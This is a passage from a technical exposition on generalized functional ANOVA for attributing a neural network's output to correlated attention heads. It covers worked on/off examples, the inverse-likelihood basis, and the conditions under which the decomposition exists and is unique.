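| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.950 | 0.950 | −0.700 |

The two-head term is nonzero in every state, although the heads do not interact. Its interaction contrast, $-0.700 + 0.117 + 0.117 + 0.467$, is zero up to rounding, so the term is a sum of two one-head functions. It equals $-0.583(A - 0.4) - 0.583(B - 0.4)$, where 0.583 is the correlation between the heads. Each main effect has a slope of 1.583 instead of 1, and the two-head term cancels the extra 0.583.

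In *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables*, Hart and Gremaud (2018) work through the same sum for two normal variables with equal variances and correlation $\rho$. The shares are $(1+\rho)/2$ for each variable and $-\rho$ for the pair. These expressions also hold for our two heads, and give 79.2% for each head and −58.3% for the pair.

When the coefficients are unequal, the formula attributes part of one head's effect to the other. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) applies it to $\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$, again with standard normal variables. The main effect of $x_1$ is $(\beta_1 + \beta_2\rho)x_1$, so each variable picks up part of the other's coefficient. In the extreme case $f = A$, the output does not depend on $B$, but the formula still gives $B$ a main effect with slope 0.583 and 34.0%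 of the variance, then cancels that effect with a "two-head" term that depends only on $B$.

### Observing a head and setting it

All of these errors occur because conditioning on one head also changes how often the other is on. Among inputs with $A$ on, $B$ is on 75% of the time, compared with 16.7% among inputs with $A$ off. The sum's slope of 1.583 therefore includes 1 from $A$ itself and 0.583 from the change in $B$. If the experimenter instead *sets* $A$ and lets $B$ keep its ordinary distribution, $B$ is on 40% of the time whether $A$ is on or off, and the slope is 1. The AND's slopes of 0.75 and 0.40 in the previous section differed for the same reason.

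In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain the difference with the do-operator, the causal-inference notation for setting a variable by intervention. When a common cause drives several variables, observing one gives information about the others. Setting it breaks its link to the others but leaves them dependent on one another. In a resampling experiment, this corresponds to fixing $A$ and taking all the other listed activations from one donor. According to *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (2023), the observed and interventional distributions are the same only for a variable with no causal parents. A head always has causal parents because it computes its activation from the input text.

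Measuring $f$ by intervention does not solve this problem. Interventions deal with *unlisted* components, which were the subject of the previous section's warning about regression, but here both heads are listed and every value of $f$ is correct. The problem arises at the next step, when the analyst groups the runs by the state of $A$ and averages over the states of $B$ observed in each group.

One could replace every conditional average with an average taken with the head set to a given value. Fumagalli and colleagues compare the two and find that setting the head correctly gives no interaction for a linear function. For $A + B$, it gives slopes of 1 and a two-head term of zero. Janzing and colleagues recommend this kind of average for attributing a model's output to its input features, partly because it gives no credit to unused features.

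However, it does not give an ANOVA of ordinary behaviour. For the AND, the main effect of $A$ becomes $0.4A - 0.30$, which averages −0.14 on ordinary inputs instead of zero. The two-head term averages 0.35 when $A$ is on and 0.233 when it is off, so hierarchical orthogonality still fails. These averages are correct for the product distribution, but the output variance under that distribution is 0.1344, compared with 0.21 on ordinary inputs.

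### What an analyst would see

The standard formula gives these shares of the output variance for the three functions above:

| Output | A | B | Remainder | Interaction under independent resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $AB$ | 64.3% | 64.3% | −28.6% | 42.9% |
| $A + B$ | 79.2% | 79.2% | −58.3% | 0% |
| $A$ | 100% | 34.0% | −34.0% | 0% |

The most obvious symptom is that the first-order shares sum to more than one, which leaves a negative remainder. With independent variables, this can happen only through sampling error. An analyst who computes the variance of the two-head term directly won't get a negative number, but the shares will total well over 100%.

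Total indices also show the problem. For independent variables, a head's total index is at least as large as its first-order share, but Hart and Gremaud point out that dependence can reverse this order. For the AND, each head's first-order share is 64.3%, but its total index is only 35.7%, the same figure that matched donors gave in the previous section. The two totals sum to 71.4%, whereas for independent variables they would sum to at least 100%. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) lists both problems, first-order effects that exceed the output variance and total effects that fall short of it.

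The formula can also give wrong shares that look valid. Suppose each head were still on for 40% of inputs, but both were on for only 4%. Their correlation would be −0.5, and the formula would assign 25% of the variance of $A + B$ to each head and 50% to their interaction. These shares are all positive and sum to one, even though $A + B$ has no interaction.

The formula can also miss a real interaction without any obvious sign of error. If both heads were on for 25% of inputs, again with each on for 40%, the formula would give each head exactly 50% of the variance of the AND and leave nothing for the interaction. Sensible-looking shares are therefore not evidence that the formula was safe to use. *ANOVA decomposition of conditional Gaussian processes for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2013) objects more generally that an index built only from variances does not distinguish dependence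 from interaction.

Repeating the analysis with independently resampled inputs reveals both failures. The false interaction in $A + B$ vanishes, and the AND's interaction appears at 42.9%. A change in the terms is weak evidence of an error on its own, because correct terms also depend on the input distribution. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which shifting the mean of one independent input changes the main effect in $x_1 + x_2$, although the function stays the same. A two-head term that drops to zero once the correlation is removed is stronger evidence that the interaction was false.

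For on/off heads, the interaction contrast leads to the same conclusion from four values of $f$, whatever the correlation, because functions of a single head cancel out. For activations with many possible values, the analyst can choose two values of each component and compute the same contrast, which is zero for every choice if $f$ is additive. Like independent resampling, the contrast may rely on combinations of values that the network rarely produces.

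## The generalized decomposition and how effects move between terms

Generalized functional ANOVA keeps the natural distribution but solves for all the terms together, requiring them to be hierarchically orthogonal, instead of building each one from conditional averages. For two on/off heads, the solution can be derived by hand. The sum $A + B$ has no interaction and the AND has a nonzero one, whatever the correlation between the heads. The size of the AND's interaction still depends on how often the heads fire together, even when the network stays the same.

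### Hooker's least-squares problem

Hooker's 2007 formulation, as Ferrere and colleagues restate it, looks for one function $g_S$ per subset of components that solves

$$\min_{\{g_S\}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(f(X) - \sum_{S} g_S(X_S)\Big)^2\Big]$$

subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g_S(X_S)\,h(X_T)\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every } T \subsetneq S \text{ and every function } h \text{ of } X_T.$$

Both expectations are over the natural distribution. The first line minimizes the error between $f$ and the sum of the terms. This error can always reach zero because one of the terms may depend on all the components, and many sets of terms achieve this. For example, an analyst could put all of $f$ into the highest-order term and set the rest to zero. The constraint rules this out because no term may contain anything that a function of fewer of its own components could predict. Under mild conditions on the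 distribution, which the next section covers, exactly one set of terms satisfies the constraint and has zero error.

For two heads, the analyst can leave out the highest-order term and use least squares to fit the sum of a constant, a function of $A$ and a function of $B$ to $f$, weighting each state by its natural probability. The remainder is the interaction. *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models* (2022) gives a short proof that this remainder satisfies the constraint. Suppose the remainder had a positive average product $b$ with some function $h$ of fewer variables. Adding $\lambda h$ to the fit would change the mean squared error by $\lambda^2\,\mathbb{E}[h^2] - 2\lambda b$, which is negative for small positive $\lambda$, so the original fit would not have minimized the error. If $b$ were negative, a small negative $\lambda$ would give the same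 contradiction.

So the constant and main effects form the best additive approximation to $f$ on ordinary inputs, and the interaction is the part that no additive function can reproduce. This is a regression, but it avoids the problem with recorded activations described earlier because the values of $f$ still come from interventions and the natural distribution only supplies the weights.

### An equivalent condition on averages

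Checking a term against every function of fewer components would be tedious. An equivalent condition is that each term averages to zero given all but one of its own components:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f_S(X_S) \mid X_{S \setminus \{i\}}\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every } i \in S.$$

This is Rahman's weaker zero-average condition from the previous section. For a main effect, it means that the effect averages to zero overall. Lengerich and colleagues attribute the equivalence to a lemma by Hooker.

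Suppose the averages are zero, and let $h$ depend only on the components in a strict subset $T$ of $S$. Some component $i$ is in $S$ but not in $T$. If we hold the other components of $S$ fixed, $h$ is constant and $f_S$ averages to zero, so $\mathbb{E}[f_S h] = 0$. For the converse, suppose $f_S$ is orthogonal to every function of fewer of its components. The conditional average $h = \mathbb{E}[f_S \mid X_{S \setminus \{i\}}]$ is such a function, so $\mathbb{E}[f_S h] = 0$. But $\mathbb{E}[f_S h]$ equals $\mathbb{E}[h^2]$, so $h$ must be zero.

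In the standard decomposition, the terms can be computed in order, starting from the constant, because each term depends only on terms in fewer variables. Rahman shows that the generalized terms are coupled. The main effect of $A$ at a given value is the output averaged over the natural joint distribution of the other components, with $A$ fixed at that value, minus the constant and the same kind of average of every interaction that contains $A$. These interaction averages are zero when the components are independent but generally nonzero when they are correlated, so the main effects and interactions have to be solved for together.

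### The solution for two on/off heads

Let $I(a,b)$ be the interaction and $p(a,b)$ the probability of each state. Among inputs with $B = b$, the interaction must average to zero:

$$p(1,b)\,I(1,b) + p(0,b)\,I(0,b) = 0.$$

The product $p \cdot I$ therefore keeps its size and changes its sign when $A$ switches. By the same argument, it does so when $B$ switches. If its value at (1,1) is $c$, its value is $-c$ at (1,0) and (0,1), and $c$ again at (0,0). Hence

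$$I(a,b) = \frac{c\,s(a,b)}{p(a,b)},$$

where $s$ is +1 on (1,1) and (0,0) and −1 on the other two states.

Only the number $c$ is left to find, and it comes from the interaction contrast, $\Delta = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$. The constant and the main effects cancel in this contrast, so the interaction alone must have contrast $\Delta$. Multiplying each value of $I$ by its sign $s$ and adding gives $c \sum 1/p$, where the sum runs over the four states. Therefore

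$$c = \frac{\Delta}{\sum 1/p}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(I) = \sum p\,\frac{c^2}{p^2} = \frac{\Delta^2}{\sum 1/p}.$$

Under the formula, an additive function has no interaction because its contrast is zero. Rare states also limit the interaction's variance. The sum is larger than $1/p$ for the rarest state, so the variance is smaller than $\Delta^2$ times that state's probability. If one of the four states never occurs, the formula no longer applies and the split is not unique.

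In the running example, the four probabilities are 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so $\sum 1/p = 2 + 10 + 10 + 3.33 = 25.33$. The two states in which only one head is on contribute 20 of this total. For the AND, $\Delta = 1$, so $c$ and the interaction's variance are both 0.0395. Subtracting the interaction from the output leaves an additive function with a slope of 0.474 in each head.

| A | B | Probability | Output | Constant | Main effect of A | Main effect of B | Interaction |
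|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.189 | −0.189 | 0.079 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.284 | −0.189 | −0.395 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.189 | 0.284 | −0.395 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.284 | 0.284 | 0.132 |

When $A$ is on, the interaction now averages $0.75 \times 0.132 - 0.25 \times 0.395 = 0$, compared with −0.2625 under the standard formula. The state of $A$ therefore no longer predicts the interaction's average. The main effects still covary because the heads are correlated, and a later section covers that part of the variance.

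Rahman's method gives the same main effect. With $A$ set to on and $B$ on for 40% of inputs, the output averages 0.40, and subtracting the constant leaves 0.10. The interaction, averaged over $B$ in the same way, is $0.4 \times 0.132 - 0.6 \times 0.395 = -0.184$. Subtracting this from 0.10 gives a main effect of 0.284.

### Why the main effect changes

The AND's generalized slope of 0.474 lies between the 0.75 from conditioning on $A$ and the 0.40 from setting it. Like the 0.40, it is an average of what $A$ does when $B$ is on (one unit) and when $B$ is off (nothing), but with different weights. Rearranging the two-head solution shows that each state of $B$ has a weight proportional to

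$$P(B = b) \times \mathrm{Var}(A \mid B = b).$$

Least squares gives little weight to a state of $B$ in which $A$ hardly varies, because that state provides little information about the slope of $A$. In the running example, $A$ is on in 75% of cases when $B$ is on, so the weight for that state is $0.4 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.075$. When $B$ is off, $A$ is on in one case in six, and the weight is $0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \times \tfrac{5}{6} = 0.083$. The state with $B$ on therefore has a share of $0.075 / 0.158 = 0.474$ of the total weight. If the heads were independent, $A$ would vary equally in both states, and the shares would equal the states' frequencies, 0.4 and 0.6.

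The same weights explain why an OR changes in the opposite direction. In an OR, $A$ matters only when $B$ is off. Correlation lowers the weight of that state from 0.60 to 0.526, so the slope also falls.

### The same network under two distributions

The table compares four functions of the two heads, first with independent heads and then with the natural distribution of the running example. Each head is on for 40% of inputs in both cases. Exclusive-or (XOR) outputs 1 when exactly one head is on.

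| Function | Contrast | Main-effect slope, independent | Main-effect slope, natural | Interaction share, independent | Interaction share, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0.40 | 0.474 | 42.9% | 18.8% |
| OR | −1 | 0.60 | 0.526 | 25.0% | 15.8% |
| XOR | −2 | 0.20 | 0.053 | 92.3% | 98.7% |
| $A + B$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

None of these functions changes between the two distributions. The AND still outputs 1 only when both heads are on, and its contrast is still 1. But the interaction's share of the variance falls by more than half, and each head's main effect grows.

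The AND's share falls partly because the variance of the interaction drops from 0.0576 to 0.0395, as the states in which the heads disagree become rarer, and partly because the output variance rises from 0.1344 to 0.21. For the OR, the output variance barely changes (0.2304 to 0.25), so nearly all of the drop in its share comes from the smaller interaction variance.

Correlation can make interactions look larger as well as smaller. The XOR's interaction share rises because its output variance falls faster than the variance of its interaction. The effect also depends on the sign of the correlation. If both heads were on for 4% of inputs (a correlation of −0.5), the AND's slope would be 0.20 and its interaction share 75%. If both were on for 38% (a correlation of 0.92), the slope would be close to one half and the interaction share about 4%.

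The previous section also described a case, with both heads on for 25% of inputs, in which the standard formula missed the AND's interaction completely. The generalized decomposition attributes 27.3% of the variance in that case to the interaction.

The interaction contrast depends only on the function, but the division into main effects and interaction also depends on the distribution. For example, two groups might study the same network on different sets of prompts, one in which the two heads fire independently and one in which they tend to fire together. The groups could report interaction shares of 42.9% and 18.8%, respectively, and both be correct for their own prompts. These shares alone don't show that the heads interact more strongly on one set than on the other. If the contrasts are equal, the difference in shares comes from the prompts.

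For two components with many possible values, the same holds for every contrast that uses two values of each. Changing the distribution can therefore alter the interaction only by adding or removing a function of a single component. When a third component matters, the contrast between the first two can depend on its value. If $f = ABC$, the contrast between $A$ and $B$ is 1 when $C$ is on and 0 when $C$ is off, and the term for $A$ and $B$ blends these two cases in proportions that depend on the distribution. Only the three-way contrast, which combines all eight states, is then a property of the function alone.

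### When the main effects stay put

There is an exception for heads that are each on for exactly half of all inputs. If their correlation is $\rho$, the states in which they agree each have probability $(1+\rho)/4$ and the other two each have $(1-\rho)/4$. Substituting these into the solution gives

$$I = \frac{\Delta\,(s - \rho)}{4}.$$

Correlation changes this interaction only by a constant, which the constant term of the decomposition absorbs. The main effects don't change, and the AND's slope is 0.5 at every correlation. $A$ varies as much when $B$ is on as when $B$ is off, so the weights above stay at one half for each state of $B$.

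The shares of variance still change. The AND's interaction has a share of $(1-\rho)/(3-\rho)$, which is one third for independent heads and 16.7% at a correlation of 0.6. An analyst who plotted the main effects for two sets of prompts would see identical lines, even though the interaction's share in one set could be half its share in the other. The exception also applies only to pairs, because with three symmetric heads, part of a three-way interaction can still move into the main effects when the heads are correlated. Real components are rarely active on exactly half of inputs, so the exception is more useful for checking software than for analysing networks.

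### The inverse-likelihood basis

The form $s/p$ is a special case of a construction for any number of components with finitely many states. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, call it the inverse likelihood mechanism. Each building block is a product of signs divided by a probability. For on/off components, the block for a subset $S$ is

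$$\phi_S(x) = \frac{\prod_{i \in S} (\pm 1)}{p_S(x_S)},$$

with +1 for each component of $S$ that is off and −1 for each that is on. The denominator is the probability of that combination of states in $S$, with all other components left to vary. For $S = \{A, B\}$ this is exactly $s/p$. For head $A$ alone, it is $1/0.6$ when $A$ is off and $-1/0.4$ when $A$ is on, which is a multiple of $A - 0.4$.

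Dividing by the probability produces hierarchical orthogonality because the probability cancels in an average. Suppose we average the block for $A$ and $B$ over the states of $B$, with $A$ fixed. Each state contributes its probability times a sign divided by the same probability, so only the signs remain, and they add up to zero. This holds whether or not the heads are correlated.

For components with more than two states, the method takes one state as a reference. Each other state gets its own function, with a sign of +1 in that state, −1 in the reference state and 0 elsewhere. A head that can be off, weakly active or strongly active has two such functions. A pair of these heads has one constant, four main-effect functions and four interaction functions. These nine terms match the nine combined states in number, so when every combination occurs, any output can be written as a weighted sum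 of them in exactly one way.

The coefficients come from a system of linear equations built from average products of the blocks. In the running example, the interaction block is orthogonal to everything else and has an equation of its own, with the solution $c = 1/25.33$ found above. The blocks for the two main effects are not orthogonal to each other, and their coefficients $c_A$ and $c_B$ satisfy

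$$4.167\,c_A + 2.431\,c_B = -0.75, \qquad 2.431\,c_A + 4.167\,c_B = -0.75.$$

Both coefficients are −0.1137. Multiplying −0.1137 by −2.5, the block's value for a head that is on, gives 0.284 again. If the heads were independent, the 2.431 would be zero, and each equation would have only one unknown.

In their paper on on/off variables, Ferrere and colleagues use the same blocks with an extra factor of $1/2^{|S|}$. If every combination of states is equally likely, these become the parity functions (products of +1s and −1s) of Boolean Fourier analysis, which is therefore the special case of functional ANOVA for independent fair coins. They also computed the matrix of average products for ten on/off variables at increasing levels of correlation. The matrix is diagonal when the variables are independent. As the correlation grows, more off-diagonal entries become nonzero, so more of the coefficients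 have to be solved for together.

### Continuous activations

Most activations are not on/off, and with continuous values an effect can change its shape as it moves between terms. Rahman works through an example with three standard normal variables and the output

$$12 + 4\sum_{i} X_i + \sum_{i<j} X_i X_j.$$

When the variables are uncorrelated, the main effect of $X_1$ is the straight line $4X_1$, and the interaction between $X_1$ and $X_2$ is $X_1X_2$. When every pair has a correlation of 0.2, the two terms become

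$$4X_1 + \tfrac{5}{13}\,(X_1^2 - 1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad X_1X_2 - \tfrac{5}{26}\,(X_1^2 + X_2^2) + \tfrac{12}{65}.$$

The squares arise because the average of $X_2$ given $X_1$ is $0.2X_1$. The product $X_1X_2$ therefore averages $0.2X_1^2$, which depends only on $X_1$ and so cannot stay in the interaction. The decomposition moves it into the main effects, and the squares cancel in the sum of all the terms.

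With the other variables held fixed, the output is linear in $X_1$, but the main effect of $X_1$ is a curve. An analyst who plotted it might wrongly conclude that the output responds to $X_1$ nonlinearly. The curve can bend either way, depending on the data. In Rahman's case with correlations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the main effect of $X_2$ has a squared term with coefficient +0.68. If the two correlations that involve $X_2$ change sign, the coefficient becomes −0.68.

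The linear part, $4X_i$, is the same in all of Rahman's cases, for the same reason that symmetric on/off heads keep their main effects. Reversing the sign of every variable at once changes neither the distribution nor the products, so a product can add to a main effect only a function that has the same value at $x$ and $-x$. Such functions include the square of a normal variable, but for a symmetric on/off variable they are all constant.

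Ferrere and colleagues extend the inverse-likelihood construction to continuous variables on the range −1 to 1. In place of signs they use Legendre polynomials, a standard family that begins with $x$ and $(3x^2 - 1)/2$. Leaving out the constant polynomial, every member has an integral of zero over the range. The building blocks for a subset $S$ are

$$\xi_S(x) \propto \frac{\prod_{i \in S} \phi_{m_i}(x_i)}{p_S(x_S)},$$

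where $\phi_m$ is the Legendre polynomial of degree $m$, scaled to unit size, each $m_i$ is at least 1, and $p_S$ is the joint density of the variables in $S$, called their marginal density.

The proof of hierarchical orthogonality follows the discrete one. The average product of a block for $S$ and a block for a strict subset $T$ is an integral weighted by the density $p_S$, which cancels the $p_S$ in the first block's denominator. The second block's denominator, $p_T$, does not involve the variables in $S$ but not in $T$, so we can integrate over those variables separately, and their polynomials integrate to zero.

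With continuous variables there are infinitely many blocks, and linear independence no longer guarantees a usable expansion. Ferrere and colleagues prove that the blocks form a *Riesz basis*, which is the result of applying a bounded, invertible transformation to an orthonormal basis. The functions need not be orthogonal, but every output with finite variance still has exactly one expansion. The expansion is also stable, so a small change in the output cannot require a huge change in the coefficients. In their proof, the transformation is division by the densities. Dividing a function of $S$ by $p_S$ gives another function of $S$, so this step can create lower-order terms within $S$ but no terms outside it. The transformation is therefore triangular, which they use to show that it is invertible.

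Real activations do not naturally lie between −1 and 1, so the analyst has to rescale them. Because the decomposition is unique, any one-to-one rescaling of each variable separately leaves every term with the same value on every input.

To test the theory on a known answer, Ferrere and colleagues built an example with three variables and the joint density

$$p(x) = \tfrac{1}{8}\big(1 + \rho\,(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3)\big).$$

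Each variable is uniform by itself, each pair has density $(1 + \rho x_i x_j)/4$, and the correlation within each pair is $\rho/3$. They chose the terms from their own building blocks, so the correct decomposition is known in advance. After simplification, the terms are

$$f_1 = 5x_1^3 - 5x_1, \qquad f_2 = 3x_2^2 + 2x_2 - 1,$$

$$f_{12} = \frac{4\,\big[P_4(x_1)P_4(x_2) + P_8(x_1)P_8(x_2)\big]}{1 + \rho x_1 x_2},$$

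where $P_4$ and $P_8$ are the unscaled Legendre polynomials of degrees 4 and 8. All other terms are zero, so the output does not depend on $x_3$, although $x_3$ is correlated with both of the variables that matter. The denominator of $f_{12}$ is the part that adapts to the correlation.

The simulation used $\rho = 0.5$, which gives a correlation of one sixth, and drew 100 samples of 100,000 points each. Hierarchical orthogonality requires each term to average zero and the interaction to be orthogonal to both main effects. The corresponding cosines, which would be zero with unlimited data, averaged between 0.002 and 0.003 in absolute value. With 10,000 points, the estimator also recovered the main-effect curves and gave $x_3$ almost no effect.

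The main effect of zero for $x_3$ is weaker evidence than it seems, because the standard conditional-expectation formula would also give zero in this example. Knowing $x_3$ shifts the expected value of $f_1$ by $-x_3/3$ and that of $f_2$ by $+x_3/3$, and these shifts cancel. The curves for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are a better test, because the generalized decomposition recovers $f_1$ and $f_2$, whereas the standard formula would give $f_1 + x_1/3$ and $f_2 - x_2/3$.

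## Checking that the decomposition exists and is unique

Generalized functional ANOVA gives a definite answer only if exactly one set of terms meets its constraints. For two on/off heads, this depends on how often exactly one of them is on. In the running example, this happens for 20% of ordinary inputs, and only these inputs separate the effect of $A$ from the effect of $B$.

### A limit on what an ablation may create

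Chastaing and colleagues prove that the terms exist and are unique if there is a constant $M$, greater than 0 and at most 1, such that for every subset $S$ of the components and every combination of values $x$,

$$p(x) \ge M\, p_S(x_S)\, p_{S^c}(x_{S^c}).$$

Here $p$ is the natural density (or probability), $p_S$ is the density of the values in $S$, and $S^c$ contains the remaining components.

Their paper does not discuss ablation, but the product on the right is the distribution that subset resampling produces, because the experimenter draws the donor for $S$ separately from the recipient. This holds directly for parallel components, which don't take each other's outputs as input. For other components, it holds only if the experimenter also overwrites the kept components, as described earlier.

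The condition therefore limits how unnatural an ablation can be. No combination may occur more than $1/M$ times as often in ablated runs as on ordinary inputs. If some ablation creates a combination that ordinary inputs never produce, $M$ is zero and the theorem does not apply.

| A | B | Ordinary inputs | After resampling one head | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.389 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.417 |
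| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.417 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 1.875 |

In the running example, $M$ is the smallest ratio, 0.417. For two variables, Chastaing and colleagues show that the condition is equivalent to the natural distribution being a mixture in which the variables are independent on a fraction $M$ of inputs. The running example is such a mixture, since the heads act independently on 41.7% of inputs and agree perfectly on the other 58.3%.

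### How far the guarantee reaches

Uniqueness follows from a bound on how much the terms can cancel. Let $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{1-M}$, and take $n$ hierarchically orthogonal terms $h_S$, where the collection includes every subset of each $S$ in it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_S h_S\Big)^2\Big] \ge \delta^{\,n-1} \sum_S \mathbb{E}[h_S^2].$$

If two sets of terms add up to the same output, their differences add up to zero. The left side is then zero, so every difference must be zero.

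The proof removes one term at a time, starting with a term $h_S$ whose subset $S$ does not lie inside any other subset in the collection. By the condition, the mean square of the whole sum is at least $M$ times what it would be if the components in $S$ were resampled. Under the resampled distribution, with the components outside $S$ held fixed, every other term depends on only some of the components in $S$, and $h_S$ is orthogonal to all such functions. The mean square of the whole sum is therefore at least $M\,\mathbb{E}[h_S^2]$. This holds however the other terms are scaled, so the correlation between $h_S$ and the sum of the others is at least $-\sqrt{1-M}$. The mean square of the whole sum is then at least $\delta$ times the mean square of $h_S$ plus that of the sum of the others, taken together. The same argument applies to the remaining terms, and each removal multiplies the bound by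 another factor of $\delta$.

In the running example, $\delta = 0.236$. Two heads have four terms, including the constant, so the guaranteed fraction is $\delta^3 = 0.013$. Three heads have eight terms, and with the same $\delta$ the fraction drops to 0.00004. With ten heads and only main effects and pairs, it is below $10^{-34}$. In practice the guarantee weakens even faster, because $M$ cannot increase as the list of components grows.

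These are worst-case figures. With two heads, only the main effects can cancel, because the interaction is orthogonal to all the other terms. The correlation between the main effects is at most 0.583 in absolute value, so at least 41.7% of the combined mean square remains, about 32 times the guaranteed fraction. A positive $M$ proves that the terms are unique, and they can be stable even when $\delta^{n-1}$ is tiny.

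### Other sufficient conditions

For continuous activations, the inverse-likelihood basis of Ferrere and colleagues requires the joint density to lie between two positive constants, $M_1$ and $M_2$. This assumption is stronger than that of Chastaing and colleagues, who show that such a density satisfies their condition with $M = M_1/M_2^2$. In the running example, the density relative to four equally likely states ranges from 0.4 to 2, so this result guarantees only $M \ge 0.1$.

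Neither condition covers correlated normal variables. If two standard normal variables have a correlation of 0.2, values near $(3, -3)$ are about a ninth as likely as they would be under independence, and the ratio falls toward zero further out. Rescaling each variable to a bounded range does not help, because one-to-one rescaling leaves the ratio unchanged. Yet Rahman's example in the previous section has well-defined terms for correlated normal variables.

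Il Idrissi and colleagues cover such cases by replacing the lower limit on the density with two other assumptions.

Non-perfect functional dependence requires that any quantity computable from either of two groups of components also be computable from the components the groups share. This assumption fails if one head determines another, but it can also fail when two heads share only some of their information. For example, if either head's activations are enough to determine exactly whether a text is in English, an output that depends on the language could be attributed to either head.

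*Non-degenerate stochastic dependence* requires a matrix of correlations between groups to have only positive eigenvalues. The matrix has ones on its diagonal. Each other entry is the negative of the largest correlation between a function of one group and a function of another, after removing whatever the two groups have in common. In the running example, the only nonzero entry off the diagonal is −0.583, between $A$ and $B$, and the smallest eigenvalue is 0.417. For two normal variables with correlation $\rho$, the entry is $-|\rho|$, so the condition holds whenever $\rho$ is strictly between −1 and 1.

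These assumptions are not weaker in every case. Suppose three heads are each on for half of all inputs, agree perfectly on 60% of inputs and are independent on the rest. Every on/off combination occurs and $M$ is 0.25, so the decomposition is unique. But each pair has a correlation of 0.6, and the matrix has a negative eigenvalue. Each theorem gives a sufficient condition, so an analyst can rely on whichever one applies.

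Il Idrissi and colleagues also describe the terms geometrically. Conditional expectation is an *orthogonal* projection, which finds the closest function of the chosen components. The generalized terms come from *oblique* projections, which move parallel to the other terms instead of at right angles to the target. In the running example, the directions of the two main effects are 54 degrees apart. For the AND, the orthogonal projection onto $A$'s direction gives the slope of 0.75 found earlier, which combines 0.474 from $A$ with 0.276 from $B$. The oblique projection gives only the 0.474. The alternating-sum formula for independent variables becomes correct again when oblique projections replace conditional expectations. As the angle shrinks, small changes in the output can change the oblique projection a lot, and at zero there is no unique answer.

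### Two perfectly redundant heads

Suppose each head is still on for 40% of inputs, but $P(1,0) = P(0,1) = 0$. Then the functions $A$, $B$, AND and OR have the same value on every ordinary input. Interventions can still distinguish them, since turning on only $A$ gives 0 for an AND and 1 for an OR. But the generalized decomposition weights each state by its natural probability, so $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ get zero weight.

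The interaction must be zero, because it must average to zero over inputs with $A$ on, and only one state occurs among them. The same is true with $A$ off. The output then rises by one unit when both heads switch on, and any two slopes that sum to 1 describe this rise, such as 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2. Hierarchical orthogonality imposes no constraint between the two main effects, so it does not determine the slopes.

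The table approaches this limit for the AND, with each head always on for 40% of inputs.

| P(only A on) = P(only B on) | M | Slope of each head | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.417 | 0.474 | 18.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.042 | 0.498 | 2.1% |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.500 | 0.2% |

The function $f = A$ has a slope of 1 for $A$ and 0 for $B$ in every row. In the last row, it differs from the AND on only one ordinary input in a thousand, but the AND's slope for $B$ is 0.5. Both decompositions are unique, but an error on a few inputs could turn one into the other.

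For components with finitely many states, Ferrere and colleagues show that their building blocks can represent any function on the combinations that occur. The coefficients are unique only if every combination occurs. Otherwise there are more blocks than the data can distinguish, and the analyst has to choose among them. Ferrere and colleagues choose with a greedy procedure that goes through the blocks from low order to high and keeps each one that adds something new. They choose to favor low-order terms for simplicity. For two redundant heads, the procedure keeps only the constant and the block for $A$, and $A$ gets all the credit because it comes first in the list.

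The same effect appears in one of their tests, where the output was the sign of $X_1 - X_2 + 0.5X_3$ and $X_3$ always equaled $X_2$. The procedure selected no block containing $X_3$, although changing $X_3$ alone could change the output.

A single missing state is less serious. Suppose two heads are each on for 40% of inputs but never together. $M$ is zero, yet their correlation is only −0.67, so the assumptions of Il Idrissi and colleagues hold and the main effects are unique. The interaction must again be zero. An exclusive-or therefore looks additive, with a slope of 1 for each head, even though its interaction contrast is −2.

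Ferrere and colleagues analyze the same pattern of states and also prefer the version without an interaction. On these data, their formula for the interaction block averages −1 instead of 0 because the state that would complete the cancellation is missing. An analyst with sparse data should therefore test whether the fitted terms are hierarchically orthogonal instead of assuming it.

### Where networks come close to these limits

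If the list includes everything that a later head reads, the other listed components determine that head's activation exactly. Resampling the head alone then creates combinations that no ordinary input produces, so $M$ is zero. If the list omits some of the head's inputs, those inputs can still vary, and the decomposition may still be unique.

Parallel heads $A$ and $B$ can have the same problem when their activations are long vectors. Such vectors almost never repeat exactly in a finite sample of different prompts, so within the sample $A$'s vector identifies the prompt and therefore determines $B$'s vector. A flexible enough main effect of $A$ could then reproduce the whole output. The analyst has to reduce each vector to a simpler summary, such as on or off, before the decomposition can separate the heads' effects.

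If two heads are near-duplicates, as some of GPT-2's backup heads may be, the division of credit between them depends on the few inputs where they disagree. Suppose heads $A$ and $B$ disagree on 10 of 10,000 inputs and the network computes their AND. $A$'s slope is then close to the fraction of disagreements in which only $B$ is on. If only $B$ is on in seven of the ten, $A$ gets a slope of about 0.7 and $B$ about 0.3. Even if disagreements were equally likely to go either way, about a third of samples with ten disagreements would give a split at least this uneven.

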